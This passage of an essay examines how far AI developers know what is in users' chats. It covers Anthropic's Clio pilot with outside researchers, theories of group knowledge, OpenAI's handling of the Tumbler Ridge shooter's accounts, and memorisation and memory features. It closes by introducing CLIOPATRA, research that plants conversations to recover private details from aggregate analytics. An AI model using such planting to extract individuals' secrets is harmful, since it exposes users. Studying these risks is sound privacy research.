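Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (August 2026) reported researchers' complaint that AI companies release only the data they want others to see. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who co-leads a public project to analyse real AI conversations, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Anyone can study datasets such as WildChat, but they contain more casual and creative use than a commercial assistant typically handles.

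In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups write their own questions for Clio: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held that April and May. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

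Stanford studied how people work with Claude, and Oxford studied how they feel while using it. METR wanted to know how much time programmers save, so it chose Claude Code conversations from before and after the release of a new model to compare.

None of the groups could read a conversation or run Clio themselves. Each group proposed a study and wrote a question for each facet, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped adapt the questions for Clio. The group then tested the questions on WildChat, where it could compare Clio's answers with the actual conversations. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final version on its own servers. Its staff read every title and description before passing on the results.

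*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Stanford team prepared its questions. For each facet, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels matched only 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the prompts until all the labels matched. Because they tested each prompt on the same ten conversations they had used to fix it, the perfect score is weak evidence that the prompt will work on 250,000 others.

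They also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to check that the answers varied. They measured the variation with normalised entropy, H / log K, where K is the number of possible answers, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, and pₖ is the share of conversations that received answer k. The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. The question about how much was at stake in a task scored 0.75. A high score shows that a question separates conversations, but the model could still be putting them in the wrong groups.

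The final study had 17 facets and produced 891 clusters from 249,834 conversations. For each cluster, the researchers received a description, the number of conversations and a breakdown by the other facets. They found that 56% of the conversations they could assess involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or had serious consequences if it went wrong.

Shao and colleagues also found that conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones. They suggest that people put more effort into specifying what they want when more is at stake. But they couldn't open any of the longer conversations to check whether the user was being careful, was confused or was correcting Claude's mistakes.

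This made badly worded questions hard to detect. Anthropic's researchers usually revise their questions over several weeks of runs on Claude data, but the outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic withdrew all the results for one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that the wording had distorted the descriptions.

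### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's contracts with the three groups let it review their work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It had no right to block a finding for being embarrassing. It asked for some corrections to how the groups described Clio, and it redacted or removed a small part of the results before the groups received them.

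| Group | Conversations from | Share of open-ended clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33%, not counting the withdrawn facet | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These shares are small, and Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It says that it shared most of the clusters about misuse and held back only those that described how users got around its safeguards. Shao and colleagues instead say that Anthropic removed conversations that did not comply with its usage policies, which would be a much broader category. The groups could not check which description was correct because they had no access to the originals.

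The pilot shows that people outside the company can use its logs to study their own questions without reading the logs themselves. This partly answers the complaint in Guo's article. Researchers can now investigate questions that Anthropic would not have thought to ask and publish findings it does not like. Anthropic also released the data that the groups received, so others can repeat the analysis.

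Each question still went through Anthropic. The company chose the groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them, and it paid for the runs. Its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share. Nobody outside the company could draw a second sample or check a cluster's description against the conversations behind it, so Reuel's objection about corroboration still applies to the underlying data.

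Anthropic can also change which analyses it allows. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio did not support analysis by geography, and listed this among the measures that limited its misuse. The later Stanford results include clusters for 153 countries. This breakdown probably exposes nobody, because a country is a very large group, but the earlier limit was Anthropic's decision and not a limit on what the conversations could reveal.

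### The conversations behind the clusters

The builders' claim convincingly describes what their analysts learn. Someone who studies Clio's clusters or OpenAI's labels learns how people use an assistant, but would have great difficulty finding out what Bramwick's employee wrote. The claim describes the whole company less convincingly, because the privacy layers affect only the output of the analysis.

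Anthropic says this explicitly in the pilot's threat model, which sets out the privacy risks it tried to prevent. The threat model covers an outsider working from published results, but not how Anthropic handles user data in general, how its staff use Clio or how secure its servers are. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers worked with interfaces that did not display messages. Chatterji and colleagues describe this as a way to prevent accidental access, which is a different problem from someone at the company deliberately seeking access to the text.

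Research and enforcement are also connected. When Anthropic finds violations of its rules in a research run, it passes the grouped results to its Safeguards team. These results do not identify anyone, but a safety run on the same subject could.

Clio's extractor reads the whole Bramwick conversation before it writes a summary without the company's name. If someone with the necessary access removed the instruction to omit names and asked which company the user worked for, the same model could answer "Bramwick Therapeutics". Research runs leave that information out of their results, but the original press release stays in the log store for as long as Anthropic keeps the chat.

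## The case that storing conversations is not the same as knowing them

A developer can store a billion conversations that none of its employees has opened. On this view, the company knows very little of what they contain, just as someone who inherits a large library doesn't know what is in the books before reading them.

The bank comparison, which supports the opposite view, is weaker than it looks because conversations lack the structure of bank records. A bank can look up a balance because it decided in advance to record that number in the same place for every customer. But if a user mentions in her fortieth message that her brother has stopped taking his medication, no database field holds that fact. An employee would find it only by reading the message or searching for something close to it.

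### Stored, findable and taken in

People who disagree about what a developer knows often mean different things by "knows". A conversation is stored if a record of it exists, findable if someone at the company could reach it by asking a question, and taken in if someone has understood it and can act on it.

The second condition is the hardest to define. Someone can find almost anything in a log store, including the Bramwick press release, if they already know what it says. The condition therefore means little unless the question is one the company might actually ask.

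Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998) offers the best philosophical support for treating text that can be looked up as knowledge. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

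But Otto uses his notebook constantly, can consult it immediately and trusts its contents. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, although Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is essential. A log store is very different because strangers wrote its contents, which include fiction, guesses and lies that nobody at the company has ever accepted as true.

### Two halves of a warning

Suppose Ines and Oskar work for an AI developer. Ines reviews flagged conversations, including one in which a user threatens to "make them all pay" at Friday's staff party. The user doesn't name his employer, so Ines closes the case as too vague. Oskar handles refunds. The same man has written to him from another account, using the same email address, to say he can no longer afford his subscription because Halden Freight has fired him.

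The developer could work out from these two messages which company to warn. Both are stored, and a search for the email address would find them. But each employee has read only one, so nobody has realized that a warning is needed. Does the developer know that Halden Freight is in danger?

Margaret Gilbert would say no. In *On Social Facts* (1989), she argues that a group believes something when its members have jointly committed to believing it as a body, as a committee does when it agrees on a position, even one that no member holds personally. Ines and Oskar have never discussed the man, so they have made no such commitment.

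Alexander Bird's *Social Knowing* (2010) is more favourable to the idea that a company can know what no employee knows. Bird imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery in a journal and dies. Everyone who read the paper also dies or forgets it, and later a researcher finds it through an index. Bird argues that science knew the result the whole time, because the paper remained accessible and could still inform research.

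This may help the developer's critics less than it seems to, because Bird requires more than accessibility. A group that knows things must have a structure, such as a scientific journal, that produces statements, checks that they are likely to be true, and feeds them into the group's actions or further thinking. Two messages in separate systems lack that structure, so the warning would probably not count as known on Bird's account. It might count, even before anyone had read the match, if the company routinely matched threats with refund requests and sent the results to someone who could act.

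Jennifer Lackey rejects this kind of knowledge in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). She holds that a group believes something only if a significant share of its operative members, roughly those whose views count in its decisions, believe it for reasons that fit together. She also argues that knowledge should put a group in a position to act. If the developer knew about the danger, one could reasonably expect it to call Halden Freight, but nobody at the developer knows there is a reason to call.

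American courts have sometimes taken the opposite view. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the legally required reports. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into parts and should not escape liability by doing so. This approach became known as the collective knowledge doctrine.

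Under this doctrine, the developer knows about Halden Freight, because what Ines knows and what Oskar knows together make up the warning. That knowledge alone would not be enough to convict the developer of an offence that requires intent. The appeals court also required proof that the bank had acted wilfully, which the jury could infer from flagrant indifference to its reporting duties.

The doctrine has had many critics. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that later readers had made too much of the case, since the customer gave all his cheques to a single teller on each visit and nobody needed to combine the amounts. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let a jury add up employees' knowledge to show that a company had knowingly made false claims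 to the government. The court worried about punishing a company when no one in it had a guilty state of mind. By that reasoning, the developer doesn't know about Halden Freight.

Now suppose that Ines and Oskar never read the messages, which stay in the log store. Even the generous version of the doctrine would not show that the developer knows what the messages say, because it adds up what employees know, and here they know nothing. Most of a developer's conversations are likewise stored but never read by employees.

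A company that doesn't look at its stored conversations can still be at fault for something it didn't know. If it could easily have matched the two messages and had good reason to, the complaint should be that it ought to have known. The law also has a doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. This would rarely apply here, because a developer can be sure that some of its billion conversations contain threats without believing this about any particular one.

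### What it would take to read everything

The volume of conversations is the most obvious reason to think that a developer doesn't know what they contain. At one minute each, 100 million conversations would take about 1.7 million hours to read. That would occupy about 930 people for a year if each worked 1,800 hours, and at $20 an hour their wages would come to about $33 million.

Even this would not solve the problem of Ines and Oskar. If the company assigned conversations at random, two related ones would go to the same reader only about one time in 930. Every conversation would have been read by somebody, but the readers would still need to know which ones to discuss with each other.

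A machine can read the conversations for far less. Tamkin and colleagues gave a 2024 price for Clio of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, reading 100 million would cost about $49,000, and the human wage bill is nearly 700 times that.

But no one learns what a conversation says just because a model has summarised it. Reading the company's 100 million summaries at five seconds each would take about 139,000 hours, or a year's work for 77 full-time employees. If Clio puts about 100 conversations in each cluster, there are only a million cluster titles, and one person could read them in less than a year. That person could notice a widespread kind of misuse, as happened with the spam network, but would probably miss a single threat like the one against the staff party.

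The developer could instead ask about threats directly in a second run. This might cost another $49,000, which a large company could afford hundreds of times over. Suppose 100 of the 100 million conversations contain a real plan to hurt someone, and a model catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. That would produce about 100,000 false alarms. A staff of about nine could spend ten minutes on each flag, but only about one flag in a thousand would be real. The reviewers would have to distinguish a person planning an attack from a novelist who had written much the same words.

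Finding connections between conversations is even harder. There are about 5 × 10¹⁵ possible pairs among 100 million conversations, and having a model examine every pair at Clio's price per conversation would cost about $2.4 trillion. Comparing embeddings costs little, but a threat and a refund request would not have similar embeddings. Matching email addresses would have connected Ines's case with Oskar's at almost no cost, but someone had to think of doing it.

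Machines can read conversations in bulk at low cost, so the argument that developers have stored too many to know what they contain fails. The distinction between storing conversations and knowing them still holds, because a developer has to decide what to ask about them and which answers to believe.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack injured 27 people, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

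OpenAI's systems had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company had banned it. OpenAI considered telling the police, but decided her activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said it tries not to refer users to the police too readily, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

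The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described gun violence over several days and that some employees urged OpenAI to notify the Canadian authorities before its leaders decided against it, according to Israel National News' summary. The Standard, which also relayed the Journal's account, reported that about a dozen staff debated the case. Mother Jones later reported that Van Rootselaar had discussed attacking a famous real shopping mall, according to Global News.

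Families and survivors who are suing OpenAI go further, alleging that its investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They say the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team had any part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. The two sides disagree about who made the decision and why, but both accept that OpenAI considered the case.

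Van Rootselaar had a second account. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI told the Canadian government it discovered this account only after the RCMP had announced her name. She had somehow got past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI gave the account to the police after finding it.

Official inquiries may settle some of the disputed facts. British Columbia's chief coroner announced an inquest in March 2026 but had not set a date, according to Global News' *Inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting will go ahead, B.C. chief coroner says*. The province's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June and later ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

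On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered the public release of the chat logs with limited redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed. The court was due to release them on 8 December. Until then, the public account of OpenAI's decision depended mainly on the company's statements, press reports and allegations untested in court.

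| Condition | First account, June 2025 | Second account, before the attack | Second account, after police named the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Findable | Yes; automated systems flagged it | Disputed | Yes; OpenAI found it |
| Taken in | Yes; staff debated what she had written | No, according to OpenAI | Yes |

This section's argument does not excuse OpenAI's handling of the first account, because its staff knew what she had written and could have called the police. In late February, the company said that its rules had since changed and that the same content would have been referred to law enforcement under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). This is strong evidence that OpenAI already had the information it needed for a referral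 and that its threshold prevented one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police.

Knowing what she had written was still different from knowing she would attack a school. The attack came eight months later, and if Mother Jones is right, the place she had discussed was a mall. The plaintiffs sometimes conflate the two kinds of knowledge. MLex (2026) quotes their allegation that Altman and his leadership team "knew what silence meant" for Tumbler Ridge. British Columbia, which is also suing, says a single call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. That could be true even if nobody at OpenAI expected an attack, since the police might have learned more by investigating.

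Theories of group knowledge differ on whether OpenAI knew that she was dangerous. On Gilbert's account, if the company settled on the position that there was no imminent risk, that could be OpenAI's belief even though some of its staff disagreed. On Lackey's account, the answer depends on whether the operative members include the investigators or only the leaders who made the decision. The collective knowledge doctrine would credit OpenAI with whatever the investigators knew, so it is important to establish what they concluded.

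The second account fits the view much better. On OpenAI's version of events, no employee knew about it, so the doctrine had no employee knowledge to combine. It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have found the account. *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the province's complaint says OpenAI held the user's name, email and IP addresses (which identify an internet connection), and an approximate location for both accounts. If those details matched, OpenAI could have checked in June 2025, and on any day afterwards, whether the person it had banned had come back, without waiting for the police to give it a name.

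OpenAI says it had systems to check for this and that she evaded them. The published accounts don't explain how, and the complaint as reported does not establish that the details of her two accounts matched. If they did, a search of the company's records should have found her. If she used a different name and internet connection, OpenAI may have had no practical way to find her second account until the attack.

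Other people also saw some of the warning signs. US prosecutors have charged as a co-conspirator an American who was in contact with Van Rootselaar online, and she has pleaded not guilty. The two exchanged 73,858 texts, some about killing people, according to CityNews' *Alleged Tumbler Ridge co-conspirator applies for release from jail* (2026). Her lawyers say family and friends bought Van Rootselaar ammunition even after a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and that the RCMP returned guns it had taken away. The RCMP had earlier said it never seized the main gun it believed Van Rootselaar used at the school, according to Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge*.

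If the lawyers are right about the guns, the police knew that she had access to weapons and OpenAI knew that she had described using them. This resembles the case of Ines and Oskar, except that the two pieces of information were in different organisations. No search of OpenAI's logs could have found what the police knew, so a referral was the most likely way for anyone to connect the two.

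## The case that a model could come to hold the knowledge

When one copy of an assistant answers a user in Osaka, it has no access to another copy's conversation with a user in Lyon about a divorce, but only because the developer built the product that way. The developer has both conversations and could give them to a single model. On this view, the separation between sessions is temporary, and a model could come to hold what users have collectively told the assistant, even if no employee ever reads it.

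Developers have reasons to let a model learn from its conversations with users. Real conversations show them where a model fails, and people find an assistant more useful if it remembers them. A model could also use what it had learned in any later conversation, without anyone deciding to look it up.

Conversations could reach a model in four ways. Ordinary consumer products already use two of them, training and memory features. The developer's monitoring models already read conversations to classify and summarise them, and an internal agent (an AI system doing the developer's own work) could read them if it had access to the stored logs.

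### Who trains on chats, and with what consent

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot, because the company's written policies did not mention AI training. They found no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta. Most of these policies date from May 2025, so some terms may have changed.

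Until August 2025, Anthropic was the exception because it trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a training setting for the Free, Pro and Max plans that also covered Claude Code sessions on those plans. Existing users saw the setting in a pop-up window and, after the October deadline, had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

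Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, but users who do nothing now have their data included in training, whereas before it was left out. Getting data out of the training set later is also difficult. According to the July 2026 policy recorded by ConductAtlas, users' rights over their data are limited and requests about the training dataset are complex to process.

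Consent is weakest for teenagers. Microsoft excluded users under 18 from training and Google required teenagers to opt in, but King and colleagues concluded that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably trained on teenagers' chats by default.

Some developers remove personal details first. Microsoft listed names, phone numbers and email addresses among what it removes, and Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. A filter for people's names and contact details could still leave "Bramwick" and the name of its colitis drug in the press release.

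### Why models remember repeated text

During training, a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. Later adjustments for other text can undo the effect of a sentence that occurs once, but a sentence that occurs hundreds of times pushes the weights in the same direction each time, and the model may eventually be able to reproduce it. Researchers call this memorisation. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated result in memorisation research.

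Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured the effect by inserting biographies, chats and other passages into training data up to 256 times each. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). After 16 repetitions, the larger model could identify a missing detail in a biography with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. A fact in the weights can therefore be harder to look up than a record in a log store, because the person asking may already need to know most of the surrounding text.

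The same number of repetitions had less effect in a larger training set. When Wei and colleagues planted text only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not remember it, but text planted in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout. This could increase the risk for chats, because developers often train on conversations in the final stages.

Models trained on reworded versions of the biographies, rather than exact copies, could also supply personal details. With enough versions, the larger model recalled details from a name alone better than the model trained on exact copies did.

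This is the best evidence that training could combine information from separate conversations. If 30 Bramwick employees mention the failed trial in 30 different ways, a model might learn that the trial failed. If only one employee mentions it, the model has only one example to learn from. A model is therefore more likely to learn a secret that many users mention than one that a single user confides.

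It is less clear that a model could work out what the chats only imply. Wei and colleagues planted dialogues whose speakers had assigned personalities, then asked the models to match usernames with personalities. Given a username and ten personalities, the models did little better than chance. When they were given a personality and had to pick the username, the best result was 34%, compared with 10% for guessing, and that was for chats repeated 64 times.

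Commercial models can retain very long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their tests on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though they mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised. A famous novel probably occurs in the training data many times, in full or in quotation, while a private chat normally occurs once.

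### How much would fit in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation by asking how much a trained model helps to compress a text, compared with a reference model that captures only general patterns. In simplified form, the number of memorised bits is

log₂(p_trained / p_reference)

where each p is the probability that a model gives to the text. If the trained model is no better than the reference model, the result counts as zero. Suppose the reference model gives a message a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 1 in 2²⁰. The trained model has memorised 80 bits of the message.

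Researchers trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them had to come from memorisation. The models memorised more as the amount of data grew, until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. Suppose an assistant's users send 2.5 billion messages a day, averaging a kilobyte each. Even one day's messages would then seem not to fit, since they total 2.5 terabytes, more than five times the model's capacity.

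But the 450 gigabytes refers to compressed information, and ordinary writing is highly predictable, so it compresses well. If the messages could be compressed to an eighth of their size, a day's worth would take up about 313 gigabytes, so the calculation doesn't rule out a model of this size memorising everything its users write in a single day. A year's worth would take up about 114 terabytes, roughly 250 times the capacity, so the model could not memorise everything its users write over that time.

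The true capacity is probably lower. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000. Other methods give smaller estimates. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that models store 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appears 100 times. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimated between 0.5 and 1 bit using random sequences of zeros and ones, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives an estimate of about 0.8 bits.

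| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 125 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | About 0.8 | About 100 GB |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 | 63 to 125 GB |

Very large models often use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. *Saying, Not Knowing* reports that in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time but lost only about a quarter of its capacity to store facts when trained on each fact 1,000 times.

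The weights also have to hold everything else the model has learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Still, a few secrets need very little room. Identifying Bramwick among a million companies takes about 20 bits, identifying colitis among a thousand diseases takes about 10, and recording that the trial failed takes one. A thousandth of the 450 gigabytes could hold more than 100 million secrets of this size. So whether a model holds any particular secret depends mostly on whether training would store it in the model.

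Most texts probably leave very little trace in a trained model. Morris and colleagues found that once the data exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less about each text and learns more general patterns. They predict that for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, a standard test could not detect whether an average text was in the training data. But a chat that contains a valuable secret may not be average, so this prediction may not apply to it.

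### What a model could learn from one chat

Nguyen and colleagues found that models get faster at memorising with practice. They trained small models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, then replaced all the sequences with new ones. The models learned the new sequences faster than they had learned the old ones, and the largest single-layer model memorised some of them after one exposure. That model had 57 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant, and larger models generally needed fewer repetitions.

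This weakens the assumption that a secret is safe if it occurs only once. But these models trained only on random sequences, and the single-layer models forgot the old set as they learned the new one. A commercial model trains on enormous amounts of other text, so it has many more chances to forget.

Ordinary text also provides some evidence. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined 1,767 long passages that a model called Comma copied from its training data without being given any text to continue. The opening of the typical passage occurred 25 times in the data, but 18% of the passages began with text that occurred only once. Near-identical text elsewhere in the data could explain some of these.

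The way a developer trains on a chat may matter even more than repetition. In supervised fine-tuning, the model usually learns to predict the assistant's reply, and the user's message serves only as input. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how this affects whether a model memorizes a secret. They trained models to rewrite emails and added a four-digit code to some of the replies. When the code was also in the user's message, the model could copy it but could not recall it once the researchers removed it from the message, even after many repetitions in training. When the code was only in the reply, the model had to learn it, and recall could become reliable after only a few repetitions.

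They also looked for memories too faint to show up in the model's answers. They ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how probable the model considered them and calculated

exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r

where r is the rank of the correct code. A code ranked in the middle scores about 1, and a code ranked first scores about 13.3. When every planted code occurred only twice, the scores were no higher than for a model that had never seen the codes. When the researchers mixed in other codes that occurred up to 64 times, those that occurred twice became detectable. Practice with some secrets may have made it easier for the model to learn others, as in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

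These results are reassuring for Bramwick because the employee pasted in the whole press release, so the model only had to copy the company's name and the bad news into a gentler version. Fine-tuning on this exchange would probably teach a model much more about softening press releases than about Bramwick. The risk of it learning about Bramwick would be higher if the developer also trained it to predict users' messages. The risk could also rise if a privacy filter removed "Bramwick" from the employee's message but left it in the reply, because the model would then have to learn the name instead of copying it.

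In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result for bots that handle tasks such as restaurant bookings. The bots were trained to write a structured record of what each user wanted, not to reproduce users' words. When the researchers started with no information about a booking, up to 67% of the individual details they extracted matched the training data, as did up to 26% of the complete records. When they started with part of a record, these figures rose to 100% and more than 70%.

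This is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's results, because the users' details were in the input here too. Training on each turn of a dialogue repeats the same details, and Zhang and colleagues identify this repetition as one cause of memorisation. Some matches could also be good guesses, since the number of plausible cuisines and dinner times is limited. The bots were specialised, so the percentages do not apply to a general assistant, but they show that a developer cannot assume users' details are safe just because the model is never trained to repeat what users write.

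Even if a model learned about Bramwick's trial, the information might be too old to be valuable, because training and testing a new model takes time and the company could have announced the result before anyone could use the model. Other information, such as a medical history or an old affair, would still be sensitive by then.

Developers can limit memorisation by training with differential privacy. The usual method caps how much each training example can change the weights and then adds random noise. This guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1.

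The noise also hides things the developer wants the model to learn, especially rare facts, so the model performs worse or needs more data and computation to perform as well. The guarantee weakens when several examples contain the same secret. If it covers one conversation at a time and 30 employees each mention the trial in a separate conversation, the factor can grow to e^(30 × 0.1), or about 20.

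### What memory features join together

Memory features save notes about a user or search their earlier chats, then add the relevant text to the context window of a new session. The model can then use a detail from yesterday as easily as one from a minute ago.

By 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered some form of personalisation that lasted beyond a single session, according to King and colleagues. Microsoft's Copilot stored details such as a user's name, interests and goals by default. ChatGPT's memory was also on by default, and could be used in writing queries for outside search engines.

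Suppose the Bramwick employee asks for help with the press release on Monday, a CV on Wednesday and the sale of some shares on Friday. Friday's question looks ordinary on its own, but a model with memory of the earlier sessions might have enough information to realise that the employee is about to trade on inside information.

Users have noticed that memory can connect parts of their lives they would rather keep apart. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one participant worried about a model mastering their private life, studies and work. Some participants therefore chose which subjects to keep from the assistant.

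But this kind of memory would not include the Bramwick colleague who is also looking for a job, or the supplier with the cancelled order, because they have their own accounts. It could even miss connections between messages from the same person. The man who threatened his employer's staff party wrote about losing his job from a second account, so an assistant with separate memories for each account would not have connected the two messages.

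An assistant can also combine information from different people. If a couple share an account, the assistant might mention one partner's questions about divorce lawyers to the other. A shared workspace can combine information on purpose, by loading the same files, instructions or saved notes into every member's sessions. If the press release, the colleague's CV and the supplier's email were all in one Bramwick workspace, the assistant could work out in a single session that the company was in trouble.

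Connected apps can also bring in other people's words. Under the policy recorded by ConductAtlas, content that Claude retrieves from a connected service becomes part of the user's input, and some connections stay active until the user turns them off. A session with access to an employee's email could draw on messages from dozens of people who have never used Claude.

A developer could extend an assistant's memory to every user's chats, since software that searches one user's past chats could search all of them. But the commercial argument for memory doesn't support this. People may want an assistant to remember what they told it last week, but very few would want it to tell a stranger. Developers therefore have good reason to keep linking each user's own sessions and to prevent other users' assistants from drawing on them.

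## Can one person's secret be recovered from aggregate results?

A developer may keep each user's chats out of other people's sessions and still publish statistics drawn from all of them. Usage analytics protects users only if nobody can use those statistics to work out what one person wrote. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on Clio, because Anthropic published Clio's method and prompts.

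### Anthropic's own test

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained at each stage of Clio. They had a model rate the text from 5,000 Claude conversations (an appendix table lists 25,000 for the same test) on the five-point scale from the cluster audit, where 1 and 2 are unacceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of Clio's summaries of them. After Clio grouped the summaries and described each group, nearly every description scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower.

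Roughly 500 conversations contained private details, about 75 summaries still did, and no final description did. This is good evidence that Clio rarely outputs a name or an address. It is weaker evidence against rare leaks, because 5,000 conversations produce few descriptions to check. If the clusters held about 100 conversations each, as in the paper's cost estimate, there were only about 50 descriptions. With no leaks in 50 descriptions, the true leak rate could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

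The judge was also a model looking for text that seems private. Tamkin and colleagues found it 98% accurate on 1,237 examples, but they made the private examples by adding invented details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions. The test therefore doesn't show whether the judge can tell what a text might reveal to a reader who already knows something about a user.

Suppose a description mentions a 47-year-old man with breathing trouble and a history of lung cancer. A stranger couldn't identify him, but his employer, who knows his age and has heard him struggling for breath, might learn that he has had cancer.

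### How CLIOPATRA gets past the threshold

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what someone like this employer could do by planting their own conversations. The paper came out in March, and NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has accepted it.

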